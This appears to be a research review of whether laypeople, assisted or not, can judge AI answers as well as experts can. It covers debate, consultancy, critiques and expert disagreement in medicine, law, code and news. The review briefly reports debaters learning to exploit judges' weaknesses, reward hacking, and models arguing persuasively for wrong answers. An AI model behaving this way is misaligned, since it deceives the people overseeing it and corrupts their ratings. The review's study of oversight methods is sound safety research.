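In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) asked 115 people, mostly from Germany, Britain and Switzerland, to judge 15 pieces of chatbot advice, five of them inaccurate, on chest pain, rashes, headaches, heartburn and fever in a child. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested 86 people who could read Python, two-thirds of them professional developers. Each person saw ten short functions paired with AI-written assertions, which are lines of code meant to check whether a function's output is right. About half the assertions were wrong.

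| | Raters | Accepted when correct | Accepted when incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufman, Murali and colleagues | 86 programmers | 74% | 51% |
| Denecke and Gabarron | 115 members of the public | 75% | 23% |
| Shekar and colleagues | 96 members of the public | 95% | 87% |

The figures for Denecke and Gabarron are averages over their scenarios, and another 19% of responses to the inaccurate advice were neutral. In all three studies, raters accepted correct items more often than incorrect ones, so they were not simply guessing. But the difference in acceptance rates ranges from 8 to 52 percentage points.

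The definition of "incorrect" probably explains much of that range. Shekar and colleagues asked four physicians whether each AI answer was accurate and allowed "maybe" as a response. An answer that got three "maybe" ratings and one "yes" counted as low in accuracy, so laypeople who accepted it weren't clearly wrong.

The physicians' labels, which served as the reference standard, may also have been too harsh. Three of the four physicians rated the doctors' answers as well, knowing the source of each answer, and scored the AI much lower. Six other physicians who did not know the source found no significant difference. Because the two groups were different people, knowing the source may not be the only reason their ratings differed.

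Denecke and Gabarron used plainer mistakes about familiar complaints, but they set the labels themselves without consulting a clinician. Participants did worst where errors could be most dangerous. Only 42% rejected the bad advice about chest pain, and only 42% rejected the bad advice about a headache with disturbed vision, compared with 77% for heartburn. People who felt confident about understanding health information did not differ detectably from the others in how much they trusted the advice. Participants also tended to see the chatbot as confident whether its wording was firm or tentative. If that is typical, asking a model to use more tentative wording may not help raters much.

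The programmers' results are the most surprising because these participants were not laypeople. For a function that listed the elements two lists had in common, 92% of participants who saw a correct assertion recognised it as correct, but only 10% of those who saw the incorrect one noticed the fault. The fault appears only when the first list contains duplicates. People who accepted a wrong assertion took 97 seconds on average, while those who caught the mistake took 123. Participants were equally confident whether they missed the mistake or caught it. Neither programming experience nor experience with assertions predicted who would be right.

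A rater who knows the language and has everything she needs on the screen can thus still miss the fault because she stops looking once the answer seems plausible. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, found the same among people with no programming experience. Ten marketing and sales professionals read plain-English accounts of an AI system's analyses of sales data. The researchers warned them that the analyses often contained mistakes and offered a bonus to the three who did best.

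Participants didn't catch any flaw consistently, including several that required only common sense or a knowledge of marketing. Most didn't notice that an analysis of sudden sales peaks had ignored holidays. Five of the ten noticed that the AI had tested only $1,000 when asked for the best price between $800 and $1,200. In a second survey, the researchers set out each analysis as a list of steps, and eight out of nine people noticed the pricing flaw.

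Virk and Liu did not test professional analysts, so they can't say how large the gap is. But their results weaken premise 2 as well as premise 3. If people miss errors they have the knowledge to catch, and catch more of them when the layout changes, then lack of knowledge is only part of the problem. Participants were also better at spotting explicit mistakes than omissions, and the answer about clotting factors failed because of an omission.

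For law, the evidence covers laypeople's preferences but not their accuracy. In *Objection Overruled!* (2024), laypeople who didn't know the source were more willing to act on legal advice from a language model than on advice from lawyers. The model's advice was also harder to read on a standard measure, and the researchers suggest that people may have mistaken complexity for quality. The study didn't check which advice was better, so it can't show whether the laypeople chose badly.

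### Machine translation and hard science questions

Two older results shaped the view that laypeople can't judge AI output. One is from *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021), which re-examined the leading English-to-German and Chinese-to-English systems from a 2020 machine translation competition. Crowd workers had already ranked the systems. Professional translators then marked and graded every error, with access to the whole document. Their ranking differed substantially from the crowd's, and they clearly preferred human translations to machine ones. Some automatic measures came closer to the professionals' judgments than the crowd did.

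The two groups used different methods, which may explain part of the disagreement. Still, random errors should have largely cancelled out in the crowd's ranking, as they did with search engines. The crowd's failure here suggests that its raters shared an error. One obvious possibility is that they favored fluent translations, which can leave out or change something in the original.

*GPQA* (Rein, Hou and colleagues, 2023) contains 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Each has four options, so guessing would score about 25%. People who had or were studying for a doctorate in the question's field answered 65% correctly. Highly skilled people from other fields answered 34% correctly, even though they could search the web freely and spent more than half an hour per question on average.

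This large gap in accuracy shows that being able to look things up does not always narrow it. But the researchers set out to create the gap by paying question writers a bonus when non-experts answered wrongly, so the result shows how large the gap can be rather than how large it usually is. The participants also had to find the answer themselves, whereas a rater judges an answer that is already written. A good explanation could help her, and a persuasive wrong one could mislead her.

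In 2023, GPT-4 answered 39% of the GPQA questions correctly, so an expert could usually correct it. In September 2024, OpenAI reported that its o1 model had outscored experts with doctorates on the hardest part of the set, and by late 2025 the best models were getting about nine in ten of those questions right. A physicist hired to rate answers to such physics questions may no longer know more than the model.

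Search engines now often show an AI-written answer first, so a rater with web access is no longer clearly unaided. Checking answers online also does not reliably protect raters from being misled. Recchia and colleagues found that people who researched a system's answers online grew more confident in them even when those answers were wrong.

### Severity, agreement and accuracy

The clearest finding about reviewers is that experts rate more harshly. This also happens with AI answers, but less consistently. In *Exploring the Potential and Limitations of Large Language Models* (2025), ten novice programmers rated AI explanations of mistakes in students' code. The five with one year's experience gave higher scores than the five with three years' on all five criteria, including accuracy. The more experienced group also distinguished more sharply between models. But the study included only cases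 where the AI had found the right mistake, so the harsher scores weren't necessarily more accurate.

In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, the beginner reported factual errors in 46% of the chatbot's answers, the advanced evaluator in 33% and the expert in 56%, so strictness did not rise steadily with experience. Contrary to the usual pattern, Yao and colleagues found that experts gave average quality scores above 5 and non-experts gave scores below 5, although the two groups used different forms.

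Whether raters in one group agree more than those in another depends on how much the groups differ in expertise. Specialists and other biomedical reviewers were about equally inconsistent, as they tend to be in grant review, but trained annotators were much more consistent than the public when rating emotional support. The studies of poems and stories are a better guide to non-expert raters than the studies of reviewers because they included laypeople.

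The reviewer evidence helps least with accuracy, because grant review has no answer key. The studies of AI answers show that unaided laypeople accept many wrong answers, but so do programmers. None of these studies had experts and laypeople rate the same AI answers and compared their ratings with a standard that didn't come from experts' own ratings. GPQA comes closest to measuring the accuracy gap fairly, but its participants answered questions rather than rating answers. Premise 3 therefore holds fairly well for severity and for agreement among qualified raters, but the claim that laypeople are less accurate has to be supported by research on AI answers themselves.

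## Non-experts rating AI answers with help

Unaided laypeople accept many wrong answers. Premise 4 is that the help they get under scalable oversight does not make up for what they don't know. The evidence comes from experiments in which people answered hard questions or checked claims with an AI system's help.

### How help could replace expertise

Model critiques, debate and consultancy are all meant to replace a hard judgement with an easier one. Suppose a second model writes a critique pointing out that the answer about clotting factors doesn't account for the patient's high prothrombin time. The layperson can then confirm in the question that the value is high and look up what the test measures. She no longer has to notice the omission herself, which unaided raters often fail to do.

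A critique helps a rater only if it is true and she can check it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) notes that model-written critiques have helped people find flaws in summaries and code, but that critic models also invent problems. A rater who can't tell an invented flaw from a real one is just trusting the critic model instead of the one that wrote the answer. Larger models write better critiques, but their own answers are harder to criticise.

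Debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, adds a check on the critic because each side can reply to the other over several rounds. In the full method, developers reward the winning debater, which should train debaters to expose their opponent's mistakes. If the debater for the wrong answer explains away the prothrombin time, the other can point out the flaw in that explanation. Ideally, the dispute narrows to one claim that the judge can check, even though she could never have worked out the answer herself.

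The judge is still a layperson choosing between two apparent experts, so debate relies on the assumption that refuting a lie is easier than defending one. That may be false when an argument is long and intricate. An honest debater might know that a step is wrong and still be unable to show the judge why. Researchers call this the problem of obfuscated arguments.

In consultancy, the judge questions a single debater, the consultant. Researchers mostly use consultancy as a baseline for comparison with other methods. In the usual version, they assign the consultant the correct answer half the time, so a judge who always believes it scores 50%. In open consultancy, the consultant argues for whichever answer it favours, so a judge who always believes a consultant with 75% accuracy scores 75%. A new method can beat the usual version just by making judges less trusting. Open consultancy is harder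 to beat, and it is closer to what happens when someone asks a chatbot a question.

### Talking to a chatbot

In 2022 Bowman and colleagues tested the simplest kind of help by having workers hired through Surge AI answer multiple-choice questions with and without a chatbot from Anthropic. Some questions came from MMLU, a large set of exam questions from high-school to professional level. Others were about short stories of around 5,000 words, too long to read in full within the five-minute limit.

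On the exam questions, participants scored 57.2% alone and 75.4% with the chatbot. The model scored 57.2% when asked directly and 65.6% with the best prompting the researchers tried. On the stories, participants scored 48.6% alone and 76.8% with the chatbot, while the model's best score was 66.9%. Published estimates of expert accuracy are 90% and 93.5%, respectively. By these estimates, using the chatbot closed more than half of the gap between unaided participants and experts on both tasks. However, the 90% figure is a guess at how a committee of experts would score, and no experts took part.

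The experiment was also small, with four participants for each task. Bowman and colleagues hired five per task, but one person in each group scored far above the others without help (84% and 89%) and beat the model. They excluded those two because sandwiching requires participants who know less than the model. Participants saw the correct answer after every question, which a real rater would not, although their accuracy hardly changed between the first half and the second. Help also made them overconfident. When their combined, confidence-weighted vote on an exam question reached the maximum of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time.

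Participants credited their success to cross-examining the model. They asked for specific facts before asking for an answer, and they put each option to the model as a separate true-or-false question, resetting the conversation in between. Recchia and colleagues later found from the transcripts that conversations about exam questions were longer when participants ended up wrong (5.6 messages on average) than when they ended up right (4.5). A replication with a stronger model showed the same pattern. The researchers suggest that part of the gain came simply from participants answering the questions they knew and deferring to the model on the others.

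A rough calculation shows that this could be enough. Suppose a participant either knows the answer or guesses among the four options. To score 57.2% alone, she must know about 43% of the answers, since 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.25 ≈ 0.572. If she defers to the model on the rest, and the model gets 57.2% of those right, her score becomes

0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 ≈ 0.756,

almost exactly the 75.4% that Bowman and colleagues observed. The calculation is generous in assuming that she always recognises what she knows and that the model does equally well on questions she can't answer. Cross-examination may therefore have contributed something, but nothing in the overall score requires it.

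By the same reasoning, the gain would shrink as the model improves. If a person knows a share k of the answers and the model's accuracy is m, the two together beat the model alone by k(1 − m). With k at 0.43, that is 18 percentage points when the model scores 57% and 2 points when it scores 95%.

The transcripts are inconclusive, because harder questions would lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes even if the questioning helped. The explanation also can't apply to the story questions, since nobody knows the answer to a question about a story they haven't read. On that task, the length of the conversation made no detectable difference. Participants asked the model for quotations and searched the story for them. Anyone who reads English can check whether a sentence appears in a text and supports an answer, so the story questions are better evidence than the exam questions that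 help can replace knowledge.

### Questions that participants could not answer alone

For their first study, Recchia and colleagues chose surgery, law and Lojban so that participants would have little prior knowledge to rely on. The 192 participants were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% of the time after talking to the model. The model alone was right 75% of the time, so participants would have done better by copying its answers. The difference of about four points is too large to attribute to chance.

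The researchers chose four questions for each participant, including exactly one that the model answered wrongly when asked directly. Participants got 72 of those 192 questions right, or 38%, compared with about 82% of the questions the model got right. Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations and found that the chatbot had arrived at the correct answer by itself in 20 of them. In 40, participants had drawn out a contradiction, pieced the answer together from the chatbot's replies, or both. So some laypeople successfully cross-examined a model on a subject they didn't know, but only in about a fifth of the cases where the model's first answer was wrong.

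The half who had first read an argument for each answer, which is close to a one-round debate, reached 73%, against 69% for the others. The planned test found no reliable benefit. When the model was wrong, however, those who had read the arguments were clearly more accurate than the others, and they moved less towards its answer in general. Recchia and colleagues had not planned that comparison, so it needs repeating.

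Reading both arguments also left participants' probability estimates further from the truth on average. The model was right three times out of four, so people who confidently trusted it usually did well. A developer might accept these larger errors, since it pays raters to catch the answers the model gets wrong.

In their second study, Recchia and colleagues gave participants more time and web access. They paid 106 British freelancers $17.50 a question to work through 48 questions on the same four subjects over several weeks. For each question, participants read an answer written by OpenAI's GPT-4, then spent about 20 minutes researching it online without using AI. They knew that GPT-4's answers were usually but not always right. A random half also received a list of questions from GPT-4 that they might look into. For a Lojban sentence about crying at a funeral, for example, the suggestions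 included looking up the two verbs that differed between the translations.

The list did not help, as participants who received it were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those who did not and 75% for GPT-4's answers. Research made both groups more confident even in GPT-4's wrong answers, and participants' written comments suggest a reason. Many looked for something that contradicted the answer, found nothing, and took this as support for it. One participant, unable to resolve a legal question, had "no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

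That is a sensible way to score well when the AI is usually right, but the resulting labels repeat the model's mistakes and can't correct them. Poor guidance was also partly to blame. Experts reviewed the suggested questions for the 12 items GPT-4 got wrong and thought only 39% of the questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

The spread of the scores also suggests deference. If each participant had an independent 74% chance of getting each question right, luck alone would have given their scores a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points. The actual figure among those without the list was 4 points. These participants must have tended to get the same questions right and wrong, as people do when they all follow one source, though large differences in difficulty would have a similar effect. Adding more raters like these would do little to remove their shared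 errors.

Ten other people did the research without seeing any AI answer. They also averaged 73%, but with a standard deviation of 12 points. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 participants in the main study, and two did very badly. GPT-4's answers may have helped weak researchers and hindered strong ones, but ten people is a tiny group, and Recchia and colleagues did not assign them to it at random.

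### Debates judged by people

Most of debate's early successes came from experiments in which the judge could not see the evidence. Khan and colleagues (2024) had models debate questions about a story that only the debaters could read and quote from. Debate helped human judges and weaker AI judges more than consultancy did. Judges became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when the consultants were more capable, because they agreed with a good consultant whichever side it was on. Elasky and colleagues point out that debate's advantage weakens when the judge can also read the story. Some of the benefit therefore came from the debaters finding the relevant passage, but a layperson judging an answer about surgery usually needs more help than that.

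Kenton and colleagues (2024) used weak AI judges on a wider set of tasks, including mathematics and coding. When the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate did not reliably beat letting the judge answer the question directly. They also compared open consultancy with a debate in which one side defended the model's preferred answer. Debate did not improve overall accuracy, but it made judges more accurate when the model was wrong and less accurate when it was right. Recchia and colleagues also found that people did better when the model was wrong if they read arguments for both answers.

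It is harder to set up an experiment in which judges lack understanding than one in which they simply can't see a text. In two small pilots, researchers asked five people who could not program to say which of two outputs a piece of code would produce. Each pilot had ten debates and ten consultancies, with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo arguing in one pilot and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus in the other. On easy questions, the models argued so badly for wrong answers that they rarely misled the judges, even in consultancies, where no second model argued against them. On harder questions, both sides made too many mistakes. The judges could search the web but opened less than one page per session on average. The researchers dropped the project but did not count it against debate, because a fair test needs a model that can argue competently for a wrong answer.

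Models have since become much better at arguing. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 to write debates about ten scientific and technical developments, such as nuclear fusion and images of black holes. They analysed the decisions of 507 non-experts. By design, about half began with a false general belief, for instance that nobody had managed to build a reliable supersonic aircraft. Each participant chose between two specific statements, one of which fitted the false belief, then read a three-round debate about them and chose again.

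In the main debate group of 92 people, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Nineteen people switched from the wrong statement to the right one and four switched the other way. Among 80 people who questioned a single consultant, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, while their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. The consultant argued for the wrong statement half the time, so we would expect about 50% accuracy if people had simply believed it.

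The final accuracy of 57.6% in the debate result is not reliably better than chance, because with only 92 people the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 47% to 68%. The group also started below 50%, so people who gave up a false belief and then guessed would have improved too. But if people had been guessing, many more than the four who did so would have abandoned a correct answer.

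Two other groups in the experiment read similar debates and answered again before a discussion. Including them brings the total to 324 people, whose accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, with 58 switching to the right statement and 25 to the wrong one. This ten-point gain is smaller than the headline figure but much less likely to be due to chance. After reading the debates, about four in ten people still chose the wrong one of the two statements.

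Voting produced the highest accuracy. After the experiment, Carro and colleagues sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three. When they weighted votes by confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debates to 65.3% afterwards. With plain majority votes it rose from 43.1% to 62.5%, so weighting produced a net gain of two correct groups out of 72. Ordinary averaging accounts for the rest of the advantage over individuals, because if three people each have an independent 58.6% chance of being right, their majority is right about 63% of the time. Groups in which most members had started with the true general belief reached 86%, compared with 44% for the others, so voting did not correct mistakes that members shared from the start.

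Carro and colleagues also tested whether the benefit carried over to related questions. Another 89 people read a debate on one point and then answered a question about a different point within the same topic. Their accuracy rose from 50.6% before the debate to 58.4% after, similar to the other groups' improvement, but it was not significantly better than chance (p = 1.0 after correction for multiple tests). The test therefore leaves open whether the benefit carries over.

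The experiment is good evidence that debate can improve laypeople's accuracy on unfamiliar subjects. But no experts judged the debates, so we can't tell how much debate closed the gap in accuracy between laypeople and experts. No experts checked the statements either. The researchers wrote them after finding the true ones in specialist sources.

### Showing raters the evidence

In *Scalable Oversight*, a talk on Google DeepMind's work on rater assistance, Bridgers (2024) describes two ways raters' trust in an AI assistant can go wrong. Raters over-rely on the assistant if its mistakes make them less accurate than they would be alone, and they under-rely on it if they reject its correct advice. Her team's raters were worse at checking facts than the assistant, which was worse than expert fact-checkers. The team wanted raters working with the assistant to match the experts.

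Jain and colleagues (2025) tested an AI assistant that checked sentences by splitting them into separate claims, searching the web, picking out quotations, reasoning about each claim and giving a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini and used the share of runs that agreed as its confidence. The assistant judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for a single unaided rater. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest, its accuracy was 60.5%, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of raters. Sending those sentences to people and leaving the rest to the AI gave an overall accuracy of 89.3%.

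Jain and colleagues then tried nine ways of helping raters, each with a different group, on the same 280 sentences. The only one that reliably improved average accuracy was showing raters the search results and quotations without the AI's reasoning or verdict. Those raters were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 69.3% for raters without help.

When raters also saw the reasoning and verdict, their accuracy rose to about 85% on sentences where the AI was right, but fell significantly below that of unaided raters on sentences where it was wrong. Quotations alone did not lower accuracy in those cases (64.0%, against 61.5% without help). In another version, raters saw one argument that the sentence was accurate and one that it wasn't, as in a one-round debate. This neither helped nor hurt, and Jain and colleagues think raters may have ignored the arguments.

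Quotations probably work for the same reason they did with the short stories. They give the rater the information she was missing and leave her to decide what follows from it. If she is given a verdict, she can accept it without deciding for herself.

The combined system reached 91.3% when raters used the quotations, up from 89.3% with unaided raters. Some of that gain may have come from practice, because the unaided ratings dated from an earlier round. In a third round, unaided raters from the same pool scored 82.7%, up from 75.1%, and the combined system reached 90.3% with their ratings. By then the quotations no longer made a detectable difference, and the full output with verdict and confidence made raters less accurate. Part of what these laypeople lacked at first was evidently skill at the task, which they gained through practice. Grant reviewers' agreement also improved with experience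 of a particular scheme.

### When a critic helps a weak judge

AI judges are cheaper than people, so researchers can use them to study when debate works. Elasky and colleagues had a stronger model solve programming problems and visual logic puzzles. A second copy of that model stated whether it agreed with the solution and why, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The researchers compared this with open consultancy, where the judge saw only the output of the model that wrote the solution. They scored judges by averaging the F1 scores for correct and incorrect solutions.

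Debate raised the score by 7 to 16 points for three of the five pairs of models, mainly because the judges accepted fewer wrong solutions. It made no difference for the other two pairs. In the three pairs that improved, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did much less checking when there was a critic. A single critique produced almost all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

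Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and code and logic puzzles are unusually easy to check. Carro and colleagues also tried AI judges. Debate raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 85% to 90%, but the accuracy of Google's much smaller Gemma 3 fell from 72% to 48%. Still, the two conditions make sense for people too. Recchia and colleagues' second study met neither condition very well, because most of the suggested questions were unhelpful and participants often treated a search that found nothing as a successful check.

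### Optimists and sceptics

The studies that also measured the AI's own accuracy allow a direct comparison.

| Task and type of help | People alone | AI alone | People with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions, chatbot | 57% | 57–66% | 75% |
| Timed questions on stories, chatbot | 49% | 59–67% | 77% |
| Surgery, law and Lojban, chatbot | 55% | 75% | 71% |
| Surgery, law and Lojban, AI answer and web research | 73% (web only) | 75% | 73–74% |
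| Sentences the AI was unsure about, quotations | 69% | 60.5% | 73% |

Optimists can point out that people did better with help than alone in most of these rows, often by a wide margin. Debate corrected more than twice as many of Carro and colleagues' participants as it misled, and arguments for both answers seemed to help most when the model was wrong, which is when oversight matters. The methods were also crude. The original debate proposal requires training the debaters to win, but none of the experiments with people did this, and Recchia and colleagues say their results have little bearing on more sophisticated methods. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kenton and others in which training by debate reduced reward hacking, where a model earns high scores without doing the task properly.

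The third and fourth rows give reason for scepticism. The questions there needed specialist knowledge, the AI clearly had more of it than the participants, and people with help never beat the AI. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which any method had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a leading model. Carro and colleagues' result does not change that, because their consultant argued for assigned statements. They also describe another 2026 project in which training made debaters more accurate but also taught them to exploit the judge's weaknesses. The models in the table date from 2025 or earlier. A stronger model should write better critiques, but it also makes fewer and subtler mistakes, so people will be more tempted to defer to it.

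Much of this disagreement is about whether a dispute over a specialist question can be reduced to something a layperson can check. A quotation can settle a question about a story, and a medical reference work can settle what a blood test measures. But whether a surgeon should have operated sooner may depend on judgements at every step, and a debate about it could end with two plausible claims that only another surgeon could evaluate.

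On present evidence, premise 4 is too strong as a general claim. Help has made laypeople more accurate on several tasks, and on the stories, laypeople with help were much more accurate than either laypeople without it or the model. The premise has held so far for specialist subjects, but the kinds of help tested there were fairly simple. None of these experiments had experts do the same work, so they don't show that an assisted layperson could replace an expert.

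### What would show that help closes the gap

A direct test would have laypeople and experts rate the same AI answers, some in each group with help and some without. Including unaided laypeople would show how large the gap between laypeople and experts is without help.

It is easy to forget to test experts with the assistant too. Suppose laypeople score 55% alone and 75% with an assistant, while experts score 80% alone. The assistant seems to shrink the gap from 25 points to 5. But if experts score 90% with the same assistant, a lab that hires laypeople still loses 15 points of accuracy. Comparing assisted laypeople with unassisted experts shows whether help can replace training in the subject, but a lab deciding whom to hire needs to compare both groups with the assistant, since it can give the assistant to anyone.

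The answers would need a reference standard that doesn't come from the participating experts, such as tests that run the code or a diagnosis that later events confirmed. The researchers should also report how often raters would have been right if they had always accepted the AI's answer, and give separate results for the AI's wrong answers. Raters who always accepted the answers of a model with 95% accuracy would be right 95% of the time but catch none of its errors.

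Such an experiment would have to be large. To reliably detect a difference between 75% and 80%, each group would need about 1,100 independent judgements, and more in practice because judgements of the same answer are related. Wrong answers would also need to be common enough to study, since a model with 95% accuracy produces only 50 per thousand. The raters should work long enough to become practised. The quotations that helped DeepMind's raters at first had stopped helping by the third round, so a single session could make an assistant look more useful than it would be to professional raters.

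## How far experts agree about AI answers

Premise 5 of the transfer argument is that expert judgement is a sound standard for the task. Researchers without an answer key usually rely on this premise when they score laypeople against experts. But if two equally qualified experts would mark the same AI answer differently, a layperson's score depends partly on which expert the researchers hired.

Disagreement between experts limits how accurate they can be. When two experts give opposite verdicts on a question with one right answer, one of them must be wrong. If they split on 40% of such questions, at least 20% of their combined verdicts are wrong. Agreement doesn't prove that experts are right, because they may share an error.

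### News answers

Experts judging AI answers about politics agreed closely on what type of source an answer cited, but much less on whether a factual claim was true. In *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), senior journalists, policy experts and intelligence professionals helped write the standards for judging the answers, and other specialists applied them independently. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, was 0.83 for source type (such as scholarly or journalistic), 0.72 for whether an answer was politically neutral, and 0.39 for whether a factual claim was true.

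Experts agreed more about neutrality than about facts. To judge neutrality, they followed a flowchart that first classified the user's question and then applied rules for that type of question. To judge factual claims, they had to search for evidence and decide whether it was good enough. One claim was that most states openly say the structure of the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy deficit. Two fact-checkers could find the same government statements and still disagree about whether they justify the word "most". Wilde and colleagues traced most of the disagreements to how strictly experts applied the standard rather than to different views of the facts.

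The high agreement on neutrality shows that experts can apply the same rules consistently, but not that the rules define neutrality correctly. Wilde and colleagues accept that reasonable people might define it differently.

### Research papers and their reviews

Experts seem to have mostly agreed in *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), though they were judging research papers rather than AI answers. The 24 papers were about whether a virus like one that causes mammary tumours in mice also causes breast cancer in humans. Three specialists from a group of seven answered a long questionnaire about each paper. On 92% of 336 multiple-choice items, at least two of the three chose the same answer. They directly contradicted each other on only four items.

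The 92% figure is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because if three people choose at random among four options, at least two of them will match 62.5% of the time, and with only two options at least two must always match. Alpha for the same items was 0.34. Still, all three specialists gave the same answer to most of the items, and their ratings on numerical scales were usually close together. They agreed much less when they had to pick reasons for their verdicts from a list. Some chose "appropriate methodology" where others chose "inappropriate methodology", which the researchers attributed to confusion about that type of question.

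Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, also found high raw agreement and low chance-corrected agreement. They recruited 45 scientists to judge 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. For 27 of the papers, two scientists independently judged each of 908 criticisms. The scientists first decided whether a criticism was correct. If it was, they rated its significance on three levels, and if it was at least somewhat significant, they judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it.

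| Judgement | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Is the criticism correct? | 85.8% | 0.28 |
| How significant is it? | 59.9% | 0.31 |
| Is there enough evidence for it? | 88.0% | 0.12 |

The kappa for correctness is low because the scientists called most criticisms correct. Two people who each said "correct" at random about 89% of the time would agree on about 80% of the items by chance. Kim and colleagues prefer another statistic, Gwet's AC1, which puts chance agreement at about 20% for the same data and gives a score of 0.82.

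Counting the criticisms directly makes the choice of statistic less important. Both scientists seem to have called 743 of the 908 criticisms correct, since 743 went on to have their significance compared. They agreed on about 779, so they must have both rejected about 36 and disagreed on about 129. Of the roughly 165 criticisms that at least one scientist rejected, both rejected only about one in five. Experts who agree 86% of the time can therefore disagree on most of the criticisms that either of them thinks are wrong, and those matter most for oversight.

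### Health and finance

HealthBench is an OpenAI test in which an AI grader judges whether a model's reply to a health question meets criteria that physicians wrote. To check the grader, the developers had physicians judge replies against some of these criteria. According to *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026), the developers reported that the physicians agreed with each other 55% to 75% of the time. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians and found that the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Physicians said that the reply met the criterion 77% of the time, so they would have agreed on about 65% of cases by chance. By a rough calculation, that gives a kappa of about 0.37.

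Little of this disagreement came from some physicians being harsher than others. Differences between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts, and removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians barely changed the rate of disagreement. Severity also explained little of the disagreement among grant reviewers. Physicians did not disagree much more in some specialties than in others. Borgohain and Mariathas detected no benefit when physicians judged cases in their own specialty, but they could easily have missed one because they had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases that physician had judged.

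The lowest agreement comes from finance. In *Evaluating Large Language Models (LLMs) in Financial NLP*, Mohsin (2025) had five annotators, whom he describes as experts, rate 1,050 AI answers about the annual reports of seven large technology companies. Alpha ranged from −0.071 to 0.125, depending on the model and the criterion. For factual accuracy it never exceeded 0.101, even though the annotators were judging answers about a fixed passage of text.

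Range restriction is probably part of the explanation. Mohsin calculated alpha separately for each AI model, and the five models' average scores ran only from 3.92 to 4.08 out of 5. The questions probably contributed too. One asked which strategy suited the company best, which has no single right answer, and another read, as printed, "Do your operational problems as not explicitly defined?"

### Three psychiatrists

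Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, studied expert disagreement more closely than the other researchers covered here, because they also asked the experts to explain their ratings. They wrote messages from imaginary users with symptoms of conditions such as depression, psychosis and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), varying how severe the symptoms were and how openly the user described them. Four AI models produced 360 replies. Three certified psychiatrists scored every reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model had written it. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes together reviewing the scales, rating practice examples and discussing their differences.

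| Factor | ICC, one psychiatrist | ICC, average of three | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 0.209 |
| Practical next steps and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.532 | 0.131 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 0.062 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 0.067 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 0.435 | −0.024 |
| Severity of potential harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | −0.001 |
| Likelihood of potential harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | −0.014 |
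| Boundaries and ethical disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | −0.203 |

The psychiatrists' ratings had poor reliability on every factor. Across all factors, the ICC for a single psychiatrist was 0.269, about the same as for reviewers at the Austrian Science Fund. By the Spearman–Brown formula, reaching an ICC of 0.75 would require averaging the ratings of nine psychiatrists overall, and of 32 for boundaries and disclaimers, which covers how clearly a reply states the limits of an AI system.

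Three of the four negative alphas are indistinguishable from zero, but the one for boundaries is clearly negative. Jafari and colleagues take this to mean that when one psychiatrist gave a high score, the others systematically gave low ones. That is true of the levels of their scores, but it doesn't mean they ranked the replies in opposite orders. Suppose one rater gives every reply a 4, another a 3 and the third a 2. The average squared difference between scores for the same reply is 2. Across all pairs of scores in the data, the average is about 1.33, because a third of those pairs come from the same rater and are identical. Alpha is therefore 1 − 2/1.33, or −0.5, purely because the raters differ in severity.

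The scores for boundaries showed a similar pattern. One psychiatrist, Expert C, gave 92% of the replies a 2 and averaged 2.13, while Expert A mostly gave scores from 3 to 5 and averaged 3.82. The ICC for this factor is slightly positive, so the psychiatrists' scores tended to rise and fall together a little. If they had instead chosen the better of two replies, the difference in severity would have disappeared, but Expert C would have seen no difference between most pairs.

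The psychiatrists' disagreement was high for replies to the most dangerous messages. On average, a psychiatrist's score was 0.598 points from the group's mean for replies that risked supporting suicidal thoughts and 0.566 for those that risked supporting self-harm. Disagreement was about as high for replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations (0.602) and lowest for those about ADHD (0.461). Jafari and colleagues found the gap between suicide and ADHD statistically significant (p = 0.02), but these were almost the highest and the lowest of ten categories, and such extremes will differ somewhat by chance. It is safer to conclude that the psychiatrists agreed no better when a user's life might be at stake.

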